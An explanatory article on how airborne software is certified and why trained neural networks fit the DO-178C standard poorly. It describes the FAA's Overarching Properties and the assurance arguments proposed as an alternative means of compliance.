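# The Overarching Properties and the Abstraction Layer: certifying machine-learning software for aircraft

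## How airborne software is approved and why machine learning does not fit

Airworthiness certification is the process by which an aviation authority finds that an aircraft's design, including its software, meets the safety regulations. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Since the 1980s, developers have usually won approval for software by following industry standards, which assume that people write the program line by line from written requirements. In machine learning, developers instead supply examples, and an algorithm fits the program's behaviour to them.

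A working group convened by the FAA developed the Overarching Properties, three statements that a product must satisfy to be approved. A joint EASA–FAA task force developed the Abstraction Layer, twenty criteria for judging whether another standard could be used in place of the accepted ones. Both are more abstract than the existing standards, so their purpose is hard to understand without knowing what those standards require and where a neural network does not fit them.

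### From regulation to evidence

The central rule on systems for large transport aircraft is section 25.1309 of the US federal aviation regulations, whose present wording was introduced by the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The rule doesn't prescribe a programming method. It requires equipment to work properly in the conditions the aircraft flies in. A catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and must not result from any single fault, while less severe failures have looser limits.

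The authority publishes non-binding documents that each describe a method it will accept, known as a means of compliance. The FAA calls these documents advisory circulars (ACs), and EASA calls them acceptable means of compliance (AMC). *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's circular for section 25.1309, explains why complex systems need special treatment. Engineers traditionally caught design mistakes by testing a system exhaustively, but they cannot do this for a complex or highly integrated system, either because they cannot determine all its possible states or because they would need to run too many tests. The applicant may instead use development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors.

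Industry standards describe that work in detail, and further circulars recognise three of them. ARP4754, from the engineering body SAE International, covers aircraft and systems. DO-178C covers software and DO-254 covers electronic hardware. Both come from RTCA, a US standards association, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes them as ED-12C and ED-80.

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178C as one acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. An applicant who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. The European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), also allows alternatives, but the applicant must then show an equivalent level of software safety and obtain EASA's approval for the particular product. That considerable burden helps to explain why nearly everyone uses DO-178C.

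The chain ends with the applicant's own records. DO-178C lists objectives, suggests activities for meeting them, and describes the evidence that would show success. The applicant sends the authority a few summary documents, including a plan at the start and an account of what was accomplished at the end. Everything else (requirements, design, code, test cases, results, and the trace data that link them) must be available on request. In *Explicate '78*, NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C for the FAA and found that the activities played little part in it. An applicant may propose different activities, provided they meet the objectives.

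### How severity sets the amount of work

The number of objectives that apply depends on how much harm a failure could do. Under ARP4754, safety engineers list the ways each function could fail and classify the effects. Each function, and each software or hardware element (item) that helps carry it out, then receives a development assurance level (DAL), from A for the most severe effects to E for none.

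The table lists these levels with the probability limits in the FAA's circular. The counts of objectives come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. The column on structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised, is based on *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001). The tutorial covers the previous edition, DO-178B, but DO-178C keeps the same three coverage requirements.

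| Worst effect of failure | Allowed probability per flight hour | DAL | DO-178C objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 | Statement and decision |
| Major: significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 | Statement |
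| Minor: slight loss of safety margin | about 10⁻³ or less, no calculation needed | D | 26 | None |
| No safety effect | No limit | E | 0 | None |

The limits in the probability column apply to failures of the aircraft's systems, and nobody calculates a failure probability for the software itself. *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), from the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research cooperative based at Texas A&M University, explains that safety assessment treats software in purely qualitative terms. The assumption is that work at the right DAL gives enough confidence that a design error will not cause the hazard, so the DAL takes the place of the measured failure rate used for a pump or a relay.

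The largest increase in what developers must show comes between levels D and C. Holloway and Graydon found that the case for level D software rests on two claims: its high-level requirements properly refine what the system needs from it, and the executable code satisfies those requirements. From level C upward, developers must also account for the architecture, low-level requirements and source code that lie between the high-level requirements and the executable code. Levels B and A together add only nine more objectives, along with stricter coverage and more checking by people other than the author.

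### One requirement, from text to test

Take a caution light that must come on when either the forward or the aft cabin door is unlatched, and assume level A so that every step applies. The system engineers allocate this requirement to the software. The software team turns it into a high-level requirement, which might add how quickly the light must respond, and then into a low-level requirement that names the sensor signals. A programmer writes one line:

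`Caution := Fwd_Unlatched or Aft_Unlatched`

Trace data must link each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and the test results. A reviewer must be able to follow these links in both directions. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that the links show that the code fulfils every requirement and that there is no code beyond what the requirements call for.

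The testers write their cases from the requirement, not the code. They might use three: only the forward door unlatched, only the aft door unlatched, and both doors latched. Once these pass, the team measures structural coverage. Statement coverage needs every line to run at least once, which any one of the three cases achieves. Decision coverage needs the whole expression to come out both true and false. The first and third cases achieve that, but they would also pass if the programmer had forgotten the aft door. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) addresses this by requiring each condition to change the outcome on its own, which takes all three cases for two conditions. In general, a decision with *n* inputs needs at least *n* + 1 tests, or 11 for ten inputs, while trying every combination would need 2ⁿ, or 1,024.

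Now suppose that the programmer had left something in from an earlier project:

`Caution := (Fwd_Unlatched or Aft_Unlatched) and not Maintenance_Mode`

All three tests still pass, since no requirement mentions a maintenance mode and no tester would think to switch it on. Statement and decision coverage are still complete, but MC/DC is not, because `Maintenance_Mode` never changed the result in any test. Somebody now has to find out whether a requirement is missing or the code should be removed. A careful reviewer should have caught the stray term while tracing the code, but measuring coverage gives a second chance to find it.

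Tests written from requirements can show that the intended functions work, but they cannot show that the code contains nothing else, according to the official clarification of DO-178B quoted by Hayhurst and colleagues. This is the main reason the standard includes structural coverage. Tracing and coverage together support both claims, and both methods depend on being able to read the program's structure.

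### How a network is trained and frozen

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, built from layers of nodes. Each node multiplies each output *a*₁ … *a*ₙ of the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function φ, giving φ(*w*₁*a*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*). A common choice of φ replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In supervised learning, the kind that matters most for aviation so far, developers collect example inputs with the right answers. They run the inputs through the network, measure the disagreement with a loss function, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights repeatedly to reduce it. They reserve some of the data for choosing between candidate networks and some for a final test. When training ends, the layout, weights and biases of the trained model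 go under configuration control like any other design data, and nothing on board may alter them. AVSI expected the first aviation uses to employ models frozen in this way, and recommended recertifying any retrained model before it flies.

Freezing a model stops it from changing in service but does not make it correct. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists three sources of error inherent in machine learning. The type of network may be unable to represent the function the developers want. The training data are only a sample of the possible inputs. The optimisation may also fail to find the best weights, even for that sample.

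### What breaks

The AVSI study was an early attempt by the industry to identify where such a model does not fit the standards. The FAA, NASA and eight manufacturers, including Airbus and Boeing, took part. The team reviewed more than 150 papers and found that few researchers had worked on assuring the safety of machine learning, despite the large literature on it. Its report lists eight difficulties. Three industry engineers, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, later compared the US and European approaches in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, which groups much the same difficulties under five headings.

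**Behaviour specified by data.** A person can write down what the door light's software must do, but nobody can write the full specification for a camera system that recognises people or vehicles, so examples have to take its place. AVSI did not accept them as an adequate substitute at the state of practice in 2020. A training set may be incomplete, may not represent the inputs the aircraft will meet, and gives no assurance about the possibly infinite number of cases it leaves out. Human review is also somewhat less effective, because changes to an image that no person would notice can lead the network to a wrong answer.

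An engineer can print every weight in a network, but the list does not describe what the network is supposed to do. Durand and colleagues point out that models often contain millions of weights, and that developers do not derive them from physics or from requirements, as they would the constants in a conventional controller. DO-178C classes numbers stored outside the code as parameter data, and one of its objectives is that the parameter data file be correct and complete. A reviewer can check each entry in a table of engine limits against the engine's documents. There is no such document for a single weight, so "correct" has no obvious meaning.

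The program that runs a network is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds. Any input sends the calculation through every node, so one test can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe. Even where φ is coded as a branch, the loop passes through it so many times that one input will usually take it both ways. The measurement is accurate but no longer useful. In the door example, a gap in coverage exposed a function nobody had asked for, but in a network such a function would be spread across the weights, and every test would exercise those weights whether or not it provoked the unwanted behaviour.

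**Behaviour outside the training data.** Developers train a network on a finite set of examples and rely on it to generalise to inputs it has never processed. AVSI's examples include snow, fog, unusual light, a scratched lens and a sensor that has slowly degraded. One response, which the study took from the car industry, is to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model is meant to work, and to use the model only there. Even that domain contains far too many possible inputs to test, and a frozen network can still react badly to a slight disturbance. For the most critical functions, more testing cannot show that the model is safe enough, because the limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

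Mathematical proof might cover behavior that testing cannot. The study describes a method that had verified properties of small collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden nodes, but notes that even a simple image-recognition network may have 630,016. Faster methods were appearing in 2020, but nobody had yet shown that they worked on real systems.

Developers usually train a model on powerful machines, with software that may not be suitable for an aircraft, and then install it on a small avionics computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the trained and installed models can differ subtly unless developers control the transfer rigorously. Delseny and colleagues list floating-point arithmetic and response times among the likely causes. This gap is probably the easiest to manage, because developers can run the same data through both models and compare the results.

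Much of DO-178C still applies to machine learning. It covers the code that carries out the multiplications as it would any other software, but not the content of the weights. AVSI therefore called the existing guidance necessary but insufficient, and did not propose to discard it. The difficulty also grows with the DAL. Most of the objectives that depend on low-level requirements and code structure begin at level C, so fewer of them apply to a trained model at level D.

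Aircraft designers often guard against hardware faults by running the same program on several independent computers. This makes sense only if the program is very unlikely to be wrong, and the DAL justifies that belief. If confidence in the program falls, the extra computers do not help, because they would all make the same mistake. AVSI suggested conventional monitors that could take over from a malfunctioning network, but such a backup has to handle every situation where it might be needed.

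Durand and colleagues propose treating the model rather like a piece of hardware. They would estimate its probability of failure over the operational design domain, without explaining the inside of the network, and compare that with the probability the safety assessment allows. In their example, a runway detector at level C is allowed to miss the runway once in 10,000 approaches. The proposal avoids the problem of tracing weights, but it depends heavily on the test data matching real operations. Durand and colleagues also acknowledge EASA's view that such an estimate is necessary but not sufficient.

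In April 2021, a joint EUROCAE and SAE committee set up to write a standard for machine learning began by publishing *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns*. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it repeats the worries about data-driven specification, training data and unintended behaviour, and extends them to the standards for ground systems such as air traffic management. It also raises the problem of integrating a model whose performance engineers can describe only in probabilities with conventional systems that need definite inputs. Both the FAA and EASA have endorsed the concerns in this document and in the AVSI study. Since then, the argument has been over what should fill the gap. EASA has been developing its own concept of "learning assurance", while the FAA has started from individual projects.

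### A complaint older than machine learning

Some regulators wanted something more general than DO-178C well before they had to consider neural networks. In 2014 Mike DeWalt, then the FAA's chief scientific and technical adviser for aircraft computer software, proposed a Technology Independent Assurance Method. AVSI describes the method as a potentially less prescriptive framework and traces the Overarching Properties back to it.

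DO-178C consists of objectives and lets applicants choose their activities, so "prescriptive" is a slightly unfair word for it. But the objectives refer to particular things, such as high-level requirements, source code and structural coverage, and they assume a particular way of making software. When that way changes, the standard has to change too, and this has been slow. DO-178B appeared in December 1992 and DO-178C nineteen years later. The committee that produced DO-178C met from March 2005 to November 2011, under instructions to stay compatible with DO-178B wherever it could. Official recognition followed only in 2013. For newer techniques, the committee wrote separate supplements on model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (the use of mathematical proof to verify software). A developer who combines two of these techniques must apply both supplements on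 top of DO-178C and explain in the plan how they fit together.

Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction revealed a further obstacle. They repeatedly looked for a reason why meeting a given group of objectives should be enough to support the conclusion, and found none in DO-178C or its supporting material. This may not matter much for hand-written code, where decades of experience support the practice, but it matters a great deal to an applicant who wants to replace an objective with something else. If a network makes structural coverage meaningless, the applicant must know what coverage was meant to establish before offering other evidence for the same thing. A statement of that purpose, independent of any technique, would give the applicant and the authority something to measure the substitute against. The Overarching Properties state such purposes for the product, and the Abstraction Layer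 does so for the standard that the product's developers follow.

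## The Overarching Properties: three statements meant to suffice for approval

The Overarching Properties rest on the idea that approval should depend on what a product is like, regardless of how its developers made it. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains this with an imaginary oracle that is never wrong. If the oracle confirmed that an automatic landing system had three properties, and that any product with those properties was fit for an aircraft, a regulator could approve the system at once, without knowing who built it, how they worked or which regulations applied.

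Someone has to establish that the three properties are enough for approval, and then that a particular product has them. The group that wrote the properties agreed on a text fairly quickly, then spent years on how to tell whether a product has them.

### From meta-objectives to properties

The FAA held the first workshop in December 2015 to generalise the objectives in the existing standards for software, hardware and systems into a small set of "meta-objectives". It chose the participants and sought people from industry and government in several countries and technical fields. In Patmos Engineering's *Overarching Properties*, Tammy Reeve, a certification consultant who took part, says the group had about 20 industry experts.

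*From Skepticism to Understanding*, a September 2025 conference paper by Daw and Holloway, dates the workshop to December 2005. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper puts the next meetings in April and July 2016. The timeline in Holloway's *The Overarching Properties & Overarching Properties Related Arguments Part 1* (2022) puts the workshop in 2015 and lists DeWalt's 2014 proposal among the things that led to it. *RESSAC*, IRT Saint Exupéry's web page on a European project that later tried out the properties, also traces the project to an FAA initiative of November 2015.

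During 2016 the group replaced the name "meta-objectives" because it had encouraged people to compare the new statements with the objectives in DO-178C. An objective in DO-178C concerns part of the development work, such as tracing code to requirements, while a property belongs to the finished product. Holloway emphasizes this distinction by stating it twice in a footnote.

The FAA presented the three properties to the public at a workshop in Richardson, Texas, on 13–15 September 2016. The handout had no printed explanation, though there were talks and discussions. According to Holloway, some attendees were very angry and others were eager to start. Reeve remembers "confusion and concern", mostly about training, consistency, oversight, acceptance by other authorities and whether the approach would save money. Enough people liked the idea for the group to continue.

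Some of the alarm came from a belief that the FAA meant to abolish DO-178C. Holloway emphatically denies this, saying that the properties were to be an additional path and that anyone who preferred DO-178C could keep using it. But the belief was understandable, since Reeve herself wrote that the initiative could replace DO-178C and its companions.

In early 2017 the team became the Overarching Properties Working Group. Its contributors included people from Boeing, Rolls-Royce, Garmin, Pratt & Whitney and the software company AdaCore. The group finished the current text in April 2019, after mostly small wording changes, and NASA published Holloway's explanation of it that July. In November 2017 the third property was still called "Acceptability", and some later literature, including *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), uses that name.

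### What the three statements mean

The full text fits on one page. Its core is three statements:

- Intent: the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: under foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

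The labels have no meaning of their own, and eight definitions specify what the statements mean. The group avoided the words "requirements", "validation" and "verification" because people tend to ignore a written definition of a word they think they already understand, and because different branches of engineering use these words differently.

Desired behaviour means all the needs and constraints the stakeholders express, including anything the product must not do. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in what the product does and the authority to influence it. Whoever the stakeholders are, the desired behaviour must include everything the regulations require and everything the safety assessment identifies as necessary. The desired behaviour is a shared understanding and may exist only in people's heads.

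The defined intended behaviour is the record of that understanding. It is usually a set of written requirements, but the definition allows other forms, and Daw and Holloway cite a drone project that used a physical model instead. A developer might even offer a training set as part of the record, but would then have to show that the examples captured the stakeholders' needs correctly and completely. No test can settle whether a product has Intent, because that depends on whether the defined behaviour matches what people want. Engineers know this problem as getting the requirements right.

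Correctness means that the implementation (the item or group of items that the applicant wants approved) matches the record. It must match under foreseeable operating conditions, meaning all known normal and abnormal conditions, both outside the product and within it. A camera system that fails in fog or with a scratched lens therefore lacks Correctness, even if it performs perfectly on clear images.

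"All known" excludes conditions that neither the developers nor the regulators could know about, and somebody has to judge where that limit lies. Holloway warns against dismissing a conceivable condition because it seems extremely improbable, and equally against demanding an answer to everything anyone can imagine. He thinks underestimating the range of conditions has been the greater danger in the past. For this reason the group left out softer wording such as "reasonably expected to occur".

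Innocuity concerns any part of the product that the defined intended behavior does not require. The impact of such a part is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment, which must classify possible failures and show that the design keeps the risks within the required limits. An unrequested feature that only irritates the crew would normally be acceptable. In difficult cases, the applicant and the authority would have to agree on how severe the effect is, as they do now.

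The group had two reasons not to forbid everything the record does not require. First, developers often reuse an item from an earlier product and need only some of its functions. Second, they make design decisions that create new requirements, such as how often a program reads a sensor, which nobody could have derived from the original needs. The industry calls these "derived requirements". They should go into the record and to the safety engineers, and Innocuity gives some extra protection if one of them causes trouble.

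### How a caution light can fail each property

In the earlier example of the caution light for unlatched doors, suppose the safety assessment calls for a warning about the forward, aft and cargo doors.

Suppose the engineer who writes the record for the light leaves out the cargo door. The software does exactly what the record requires and contains nothing else, so it has Correctness and Innocuity, but it lacks Intent. It passes every test written from the record, yet the aircraft can depart with its cargo door unlatched and no warning.

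In another version, the record covers all three doors and the software contains nothing unnecessary. But after a brief power loss, the program restarts with the light off and does not check the sensors until one changes. Power interruptions are a known abnormal condition, so the light lacks Correctness, although it has Intent and Innocuity.

Now suppose the record is complete and the light works in every foreseeable condition, but its supplier has reused a unit that broadcasts diagnostic messages on a shared data network. Nobody asked for these messages or thought to forbid them. If they can delay data that the safety assessors assumed would arrive on time, the light has the other two properties but lacks Innocuity.

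The same defect can violate a different property depending on what the engineers recorded. If the stakeholders had set a limit on network traffic and the engineers had recorded it, the broadcasts would have violated Correctness. The leftover `Maintenance_Mode` condition that MC/DC exposed is surplus code, but it can also keep the light off when a door is unlatched. This overlap matters little because a product needs all three properties. Holloway allows one possible exception, for products that cannot affect safety, but such a product would have Innocuity trivially.

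### Whether three properties are enough

The working group assumes, but has not proved, that the properties are sufficient. Since the Richardson workshop, its members have challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three properties and still has a flaw that should prevent approval. By 2019 nobody had described one. Holloway treats this as suggestive evidence, along with some promising but incomplete attempts at a formal argument.

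The failed challenge supports sufficiency less than it seems to, because the definitions make a counterexample very hard to construct. Desired behaviour includes everything that the regulations require. If a product breaks a regulation, then whatever technology it uses, either the record of its desired behaviour is faulty and it lacks Intent, or it does not match the record and it lacks Correctness. A counterexample would need a flaw that breaks no regulation, is serious enough to justify refusing approval and still escapes the safety assessment. Such broad definitions make it plausible that the properties are sufficient, but they leave nearly all the difficulty in showing that a real product has them.

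Holloway points out that nobody has shown in the abstract that the current standards are sufficient either, but unlike the Overarching Properties, they have a long record of safe use.

### How process comes back in

Only the statements and definitions determine what the properties mean. The rest of the page governs when and how an applicant may show that a product has them.

Six requisites must exist first: the defined intended behaviour, the definitions of the failure conditions, the records of the safety assessment and of the foreseeable operating conditions, the assigned DALs, and the implementation. Requiring an implementation prevents an applicant from making the whole case without the actual product.

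The applicant must state two assumptions but need not justify them. One is that the Overarching Properties do not cover performing the safety assessment. The other is that the stakeholders know enough to express the desired behaviour. If they all overlook the same need, the record can match their understanding and still be inadequate. Aviation has traditionally inferred competence from people's success in following the rules, and Holloway suggests turning the assumption into a constraint if that inference ever stops working. The assumption may be harder to accept for machine learning, where examples take the place of a full specification.

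Eight constraints limit how an applicant may demonstrate the properties, most of which concern the development process. The applicant must define a process for ensuring the properties and then follow it. The applicant must also set criteria for artefacts such as requirements and test results, show that the artefacts meet those criteria, and keep every artefact under configuration and change control. The means of showing Intent must suit the DAL. The constraints include no matching rule for Correctness or Innocuity, though Holloway expects the rigour to carry over to them and offers a rewording in case it does not.

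Other constraints require the product to be correct as part of the integrated system or in a representative environment. The design and manufacturing data must allow consistent copies, and the product must have instructions for keeping it airworthy. The safety assessment must address the whole implementation, so an applicant cannot establish Innocuity by studying the surplus parts without considering how they interact with the rest.

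The Overarching Properties do not prescribe a particular process. An applicant could name compliance with DO-178C as the process, and Holloway recommends this as an easy first attempt. The product must have the properties only when it comes up for approval, but Holloway thinks that anyone who waits until then to gather evidence will probably face a long delay and much higher costs.

The constraint most relevant to neural networks concerns tiers of decomposition. The definition of Correctness refers only to the record at the top and the implementation at the bottom. If developers use tiers in between, they must also define and apply a method for showing that the tiers agree. For the caution light, the tiers might be the record, the high-level requirements, the low-level requirements, the source code and the executable code. The developers could check each tier against the one above it, then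 explain why these four comparisons show that the executable code satisfies the record.

This constraint applies only if a developer uses such tiers, so nobody has to invent low-level requirements for a trained model. But the group added it because engineers have no trustworthy way to compare the top and bottom tiers directly, except in unrealistically simple products. Developers of a neural network have to make something close to that direct comparison. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, describes the same gap between a trained model and the requirements above it.

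According to Holloway's 2022 slides, better assurance methods might eventually justify removing some constraints. An applicant may also use the Overarching Properties for only part of a system, so conventional code could stay under DO-178C while the trained model is assessed against the Properties.

### The criteria that the group abandoned

An official cannot decide an application from the three statements alone, so during 2017 and 2018 the working group tried to write criteria for judging whether a product had the properties. It planned to publish the criteria in the same document as the text of the properties.

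It investigated direct criteria, which would apply to the product itself, and indirect criteria, which would be used to judge whether the applicant's proposed processes could be relied on to produce products with the properties. For the caution light, a direct criterion might concern the evidence that the light works after a loss of power, while an indirect one might concern whether the company's method of choosing tests reliably includes abnormal conditions.

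RESSAC (Re-Engineering and Streamlining the Standards for Avionics Certification), some of whose members also belonged to the working group, applied the properties in several case studies. The results, available in the summer of 2018, revealed deficiencies in both approaches, though Holloway does not describe them. One likely problem is that a criterion precise enough to check tends to name particular documents or techniques, which makes the approach more like DO-178C, while a looser criterion leaves the official to make much the same judgement as before. Indirect criteria also require a reason to believe that a given process produces a given property, and Holloway and Graydon had found no such reasoning in DO-178C.

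The group gave up the criteria and published only the description of the properties. It turned to explicit arguments, in which applicants explain why their evidence justifies believing that a product has the properties, and in January 2022 it issued an introduction to these Overarching Properties related arguments (OPRAs). In 2019, Holloway had thought it too soon to know whether the approach would work. The decision also left the properties without a checklist. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* identifies the lack of one as an obstacle to enforcing the properties, and Delseny and colleagues consider them too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance.

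### Official standing

The working group wrote the Overarching Properties, and Holloway wrote the memorandum that explains them. The FAA funded much of the work on earlier drafts. More than a dozen members of the group reviewed the memorandum, though they did not necessarily agree on every detail. The memorandum is not official guidance.

The FAA once planned to give the properties a more formal status. According to Reeve's account of the position in November 2017, it wanted to publish them as an "acceptable" means of compliance, comparable in status to DO-178C. It had earlier spoken only of an "alternative" means. Several authorities outside the United States were unsure how, or even whether, they could recognise the method. Reeve wrote that the authorities would have to resolve these differences before the FAA adopted the properties as policy.

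The FAA does not appear to have issued an AC based on the properties. No draft was open for comment in late September 2026 either, when the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts.

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA describes the properties as a "conceptual framework" that could help answer how to assure a trained neural network. It classes them as research conducted with NASA and industry, and considers them promising where traditional methods do not readily apply. The agency has also adopted some of the vocabulary, calling innocuity the largest challenge for AI. But the roadmap gives no date for an advisory circular on AI. In the meantime, the FAA settles each applicant's means of compliance in an issue paper, which resolves a novel question within one project.

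The FAA has continued to fund research on the properties. Daw and Holloway, whose 2025 paper the agency partly sponsored, list case studies on drones, software tools and neural networks, and maintain that real and realistic projects are using the properties successfully. They add that the paper does not represent the official views of the FAA, NASA or the working group. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a final report from July 2026, applies the properties to a neural-network system at the most demanding assurance level. The researchers consider their findings a strong foundation but acknowledge that the approach needs more work to be robust and practical across different levels of criticality and autonomy.

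## Arguing that a product has the properties

An Overarching Properties related argument (OPRA) has to convince an authority that a product has Intent, Correctness and Innocuity. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) describes how to write and check such an argument.

### The parts of an argument

Wasson and Holloway define an argument as an attempt to convince other people that a statement, the conclusion, is true. The premises are statements that the writer thinks the audience believes, and the reasoning explains why the premises should lead the audience to believe the conclusion. A writer who is certain that the audience believes a premise may call it evidence. An assumption is a premise that the writer is not prepared to justify.

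An argument can also include bindings and defeaters. A binding connects a term in the argument to something in the real world, such as a published definition or a particular test report. A defeater is a statement that might stop the audience from believing the conclusion. Writers list defeaters after the word "unless", so they can raise an objection before the reviewer does.

To find the premises, Wasson and Holloway usually start from the definition of whatever they want to establish. Take the caution light whose reused unit broadcasts diagnostic messages on a shared network. Following their pattern for Innocuity, its developers might write:

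- Conclusion: the caution light has Innocuity.
- Reasoning: the definition of Innocuity.
- Premise 1: the developers have identified every part of the light that the record does not require.
- Premise 2: they have identified the impact of those parts.
- Premise 3: that impact is acceptable.
- Defeater: unless other units on the network will send more data than they do now.

Each premise depends on the one before it, because the developers can't judge a part's impact until they have found the part. A reviewer would probably want more support for all three. The developers could turn the third premise into the conclusion of a new argument, with premises about the most traffic the unit can produce and the longest delay the safety assessment allows. They would continue until every chain of argument ended in something the reviewer accepted, such as a signed test report.

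The developers could support the first premise with tracing and structural coverage. The developers of a neural network could not, because they cannot sort its weights into those that the record requires and those that it does not. Wasson and Holloway mention an alternative that the RESSAC project proposed. If developers proved mathematically that the whole implementation matched a complete formal specification, they would not need to look for surplus parts. But people often use machine learning because they cannot write such a specification.

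Wasson and Holloway's own example is a hypothetical drone subsystem that uses machine learning to choose manoeuvres for avoiding collisions. They trace its Correctness down to the verification plan and report, and then consider the choice of verification method. They write that a probabilistic method "P" is fit for the purpose because it has properties "X" and "Y", but leave it to future research to identify those properties. An applicant with a neural network would most need to know what they are, but Wasson and Holloway's aim was to show how to lay out an argument, and they expressly exclude the engineering questions.

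### How an assessor tests an argument

The assessor takes one conclusion at a time, with its own premises and reasoning, and asks four questions:

1. Is the form proper? The argument needs one conclusion, a statement of the reasoning and at least one premise. Any term without a well-known meaning needs a binding. In one of Wasson and Holloway's exercises, an argument fails because its writer took the definition of Intent from an unpublished 2017 presentation instead of the current text.
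2. Are the premises acceptable? Each must be relevant and believable. A premise may be common knowledge, accepted within the field, an agreed assumption, or supported by documents or another argument. Early in a project, the assessor may also accept a premise whose support will come later.
3. Is the reasoning acceptable? It must be relevant, consistent with current knowledge and compatible with the constraints that accompany the properties. Another exercise relies on tests in a simulator built for a different aircraft. The assessor should reject it, because the test environment must represent the real system.
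4. Is it justified to say yes to the conclusion? The assessor must know how much confidence the case requires and decide whether the argument provides it.

The assessor then checks that every chain ends in premises that people believe. When one argument fails, its conclusion can no longer serve as a premise for the argument above it, so the assessor must reconsider that argument too. If the caution light's developers had measured traffic on the wrong network, the third premise would lose its support, putting the light's Innocuity and the whole application in doubt.

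Unlike the question about form, which is almost mechanical, the question about confidence calls for judgement. Wasson and Holloway accept that certainty is impossible and that these arguments are inductive, so true premises make the conclusion more likely but do not guarantee it. Two competent assessors could therefore agree on every premise and still disagree about whether to approve the product.

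In Wasson and Holloway's experience, people lose track of an argument once it grows beyond tens of linked conclusions, or perhaps a few hundred. They recommend arguing only where an argument is needed. For instance, an applicant with an established configuration management process can refer to it instead. They also warn against the "uninterrogated graphical checklist", a long row of documents placed under a single conclusion with no reasoning to connect them to it.

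### Justifying the objectives as well as the work

Under DO-178C, the applicant and the authority start with fixed objectives and agree on how the applicant will meet them. The applicant later shows that it did the agreed work. Daw and Holloway call this a checklist approach, in a broad sense of the word, and consider it efficient where people agree on both the objectives and the means. For a new technology there is no such agreement, so the applicant must also propose the objectives and justify them.

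At level A, for example, DO-178C requires MC/DC, so the caution light's developers measure it and investigate any gaps. If they relied on the properties instead, they would have to say what they wanted to establish, perhaps that no unrequested condition can keep the light off, and explain why their chosen analysis would find such a condition. This is more work, but they could then replace MC/DC with something better, or drop it where it reveals nothing.

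Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, drew a similar contrast in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015). He wrote that standards essentially specify only the evidence developers must produce, whereas an assurance case also includes an argument that the evidence justifies a claim about the system.

The change also gives officials more to do. Daw, Beecher and colleagues, in *Overarching Properties as means of compliance* (2021), point out that a standard contains an implicit argument that a group of experts has already evaluated and accepted, so the official only has to check the applicant's work against the objectives. With the Overarching Properties, the official must also evaluate the argument, and every applicant may bring a different one.

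Officials would need training for this, and Wasson and Holloway leave open what the training would cover and who would provide it. They advise companies to begin with small pilot projects, and describe arguments about the properties as only a "plausible" future means of compliance. Daw, Beecher and colleagues worry more that if applicants could submit arguments in any form, officials might find them hard to interpret, reach inconsistent decisions and take much longer over each approval.

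They suggest several remedies. Applicants could use a common structure for their arguments and supply a separate document explaining the technology. Applicants could also apply the properties only to parts of a product that the existing standards serve badly. Authorities could approve a library of argument patterns for particular types of system.

A library of patterns would make decisions faster and more consistent, but it would bring back something like a standard, since an applicant who followed an approved pattern would no longer have to justify the objectives from scratch. Daw and Holloway would probably not object, because they intend the properties mainly for technologies whose means of compliance are still unclear, and expect the work to become more routine with experience. On this view, applicants and authorities would use arguments to work out what the next checklist should contain.

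### Trying the method on a drone

The 2021 case study by Daw, Beecher and colleagues is the most detailed account of the method applied to conventional software. The team came from Raytheon Technologies, its engine-making subsidiary Pratt & Whitney, and NASA, which funded the research. They studied an onboard program that predicts how a drone will move, so that the control software can steer it away from obstacles.

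The program is a simplified version of a larger model that engineers run on the ground. They trust the ground model because they have analysed it extensively and calibrated it with data from real drones, but it needs too much memory and its running time is unpredictable. The on-board version gives up some accuracy to produce an answer on time.

The team chose this program because DO-178C fits it poorly. The standard calls for detailed requirements and tests of each one, but nobody has particular requirements for the intermediate values in the model's calculations, as long as the final prediction is accurate enough. The researchers note that AI software presents a similar problem.

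One proposed hybrid approach applies DO-178C to most of the software and the Overarching Properties only to the on-board model. The justification is the US rule on engine control software, which requires an FAA-approved method but does not name one. The applicant would submit a planned argument with the usual software plan, and the authority would reply with objections until the two sides agreed. At the end of the project, the applicant would add the actual evidence and go through a second review.

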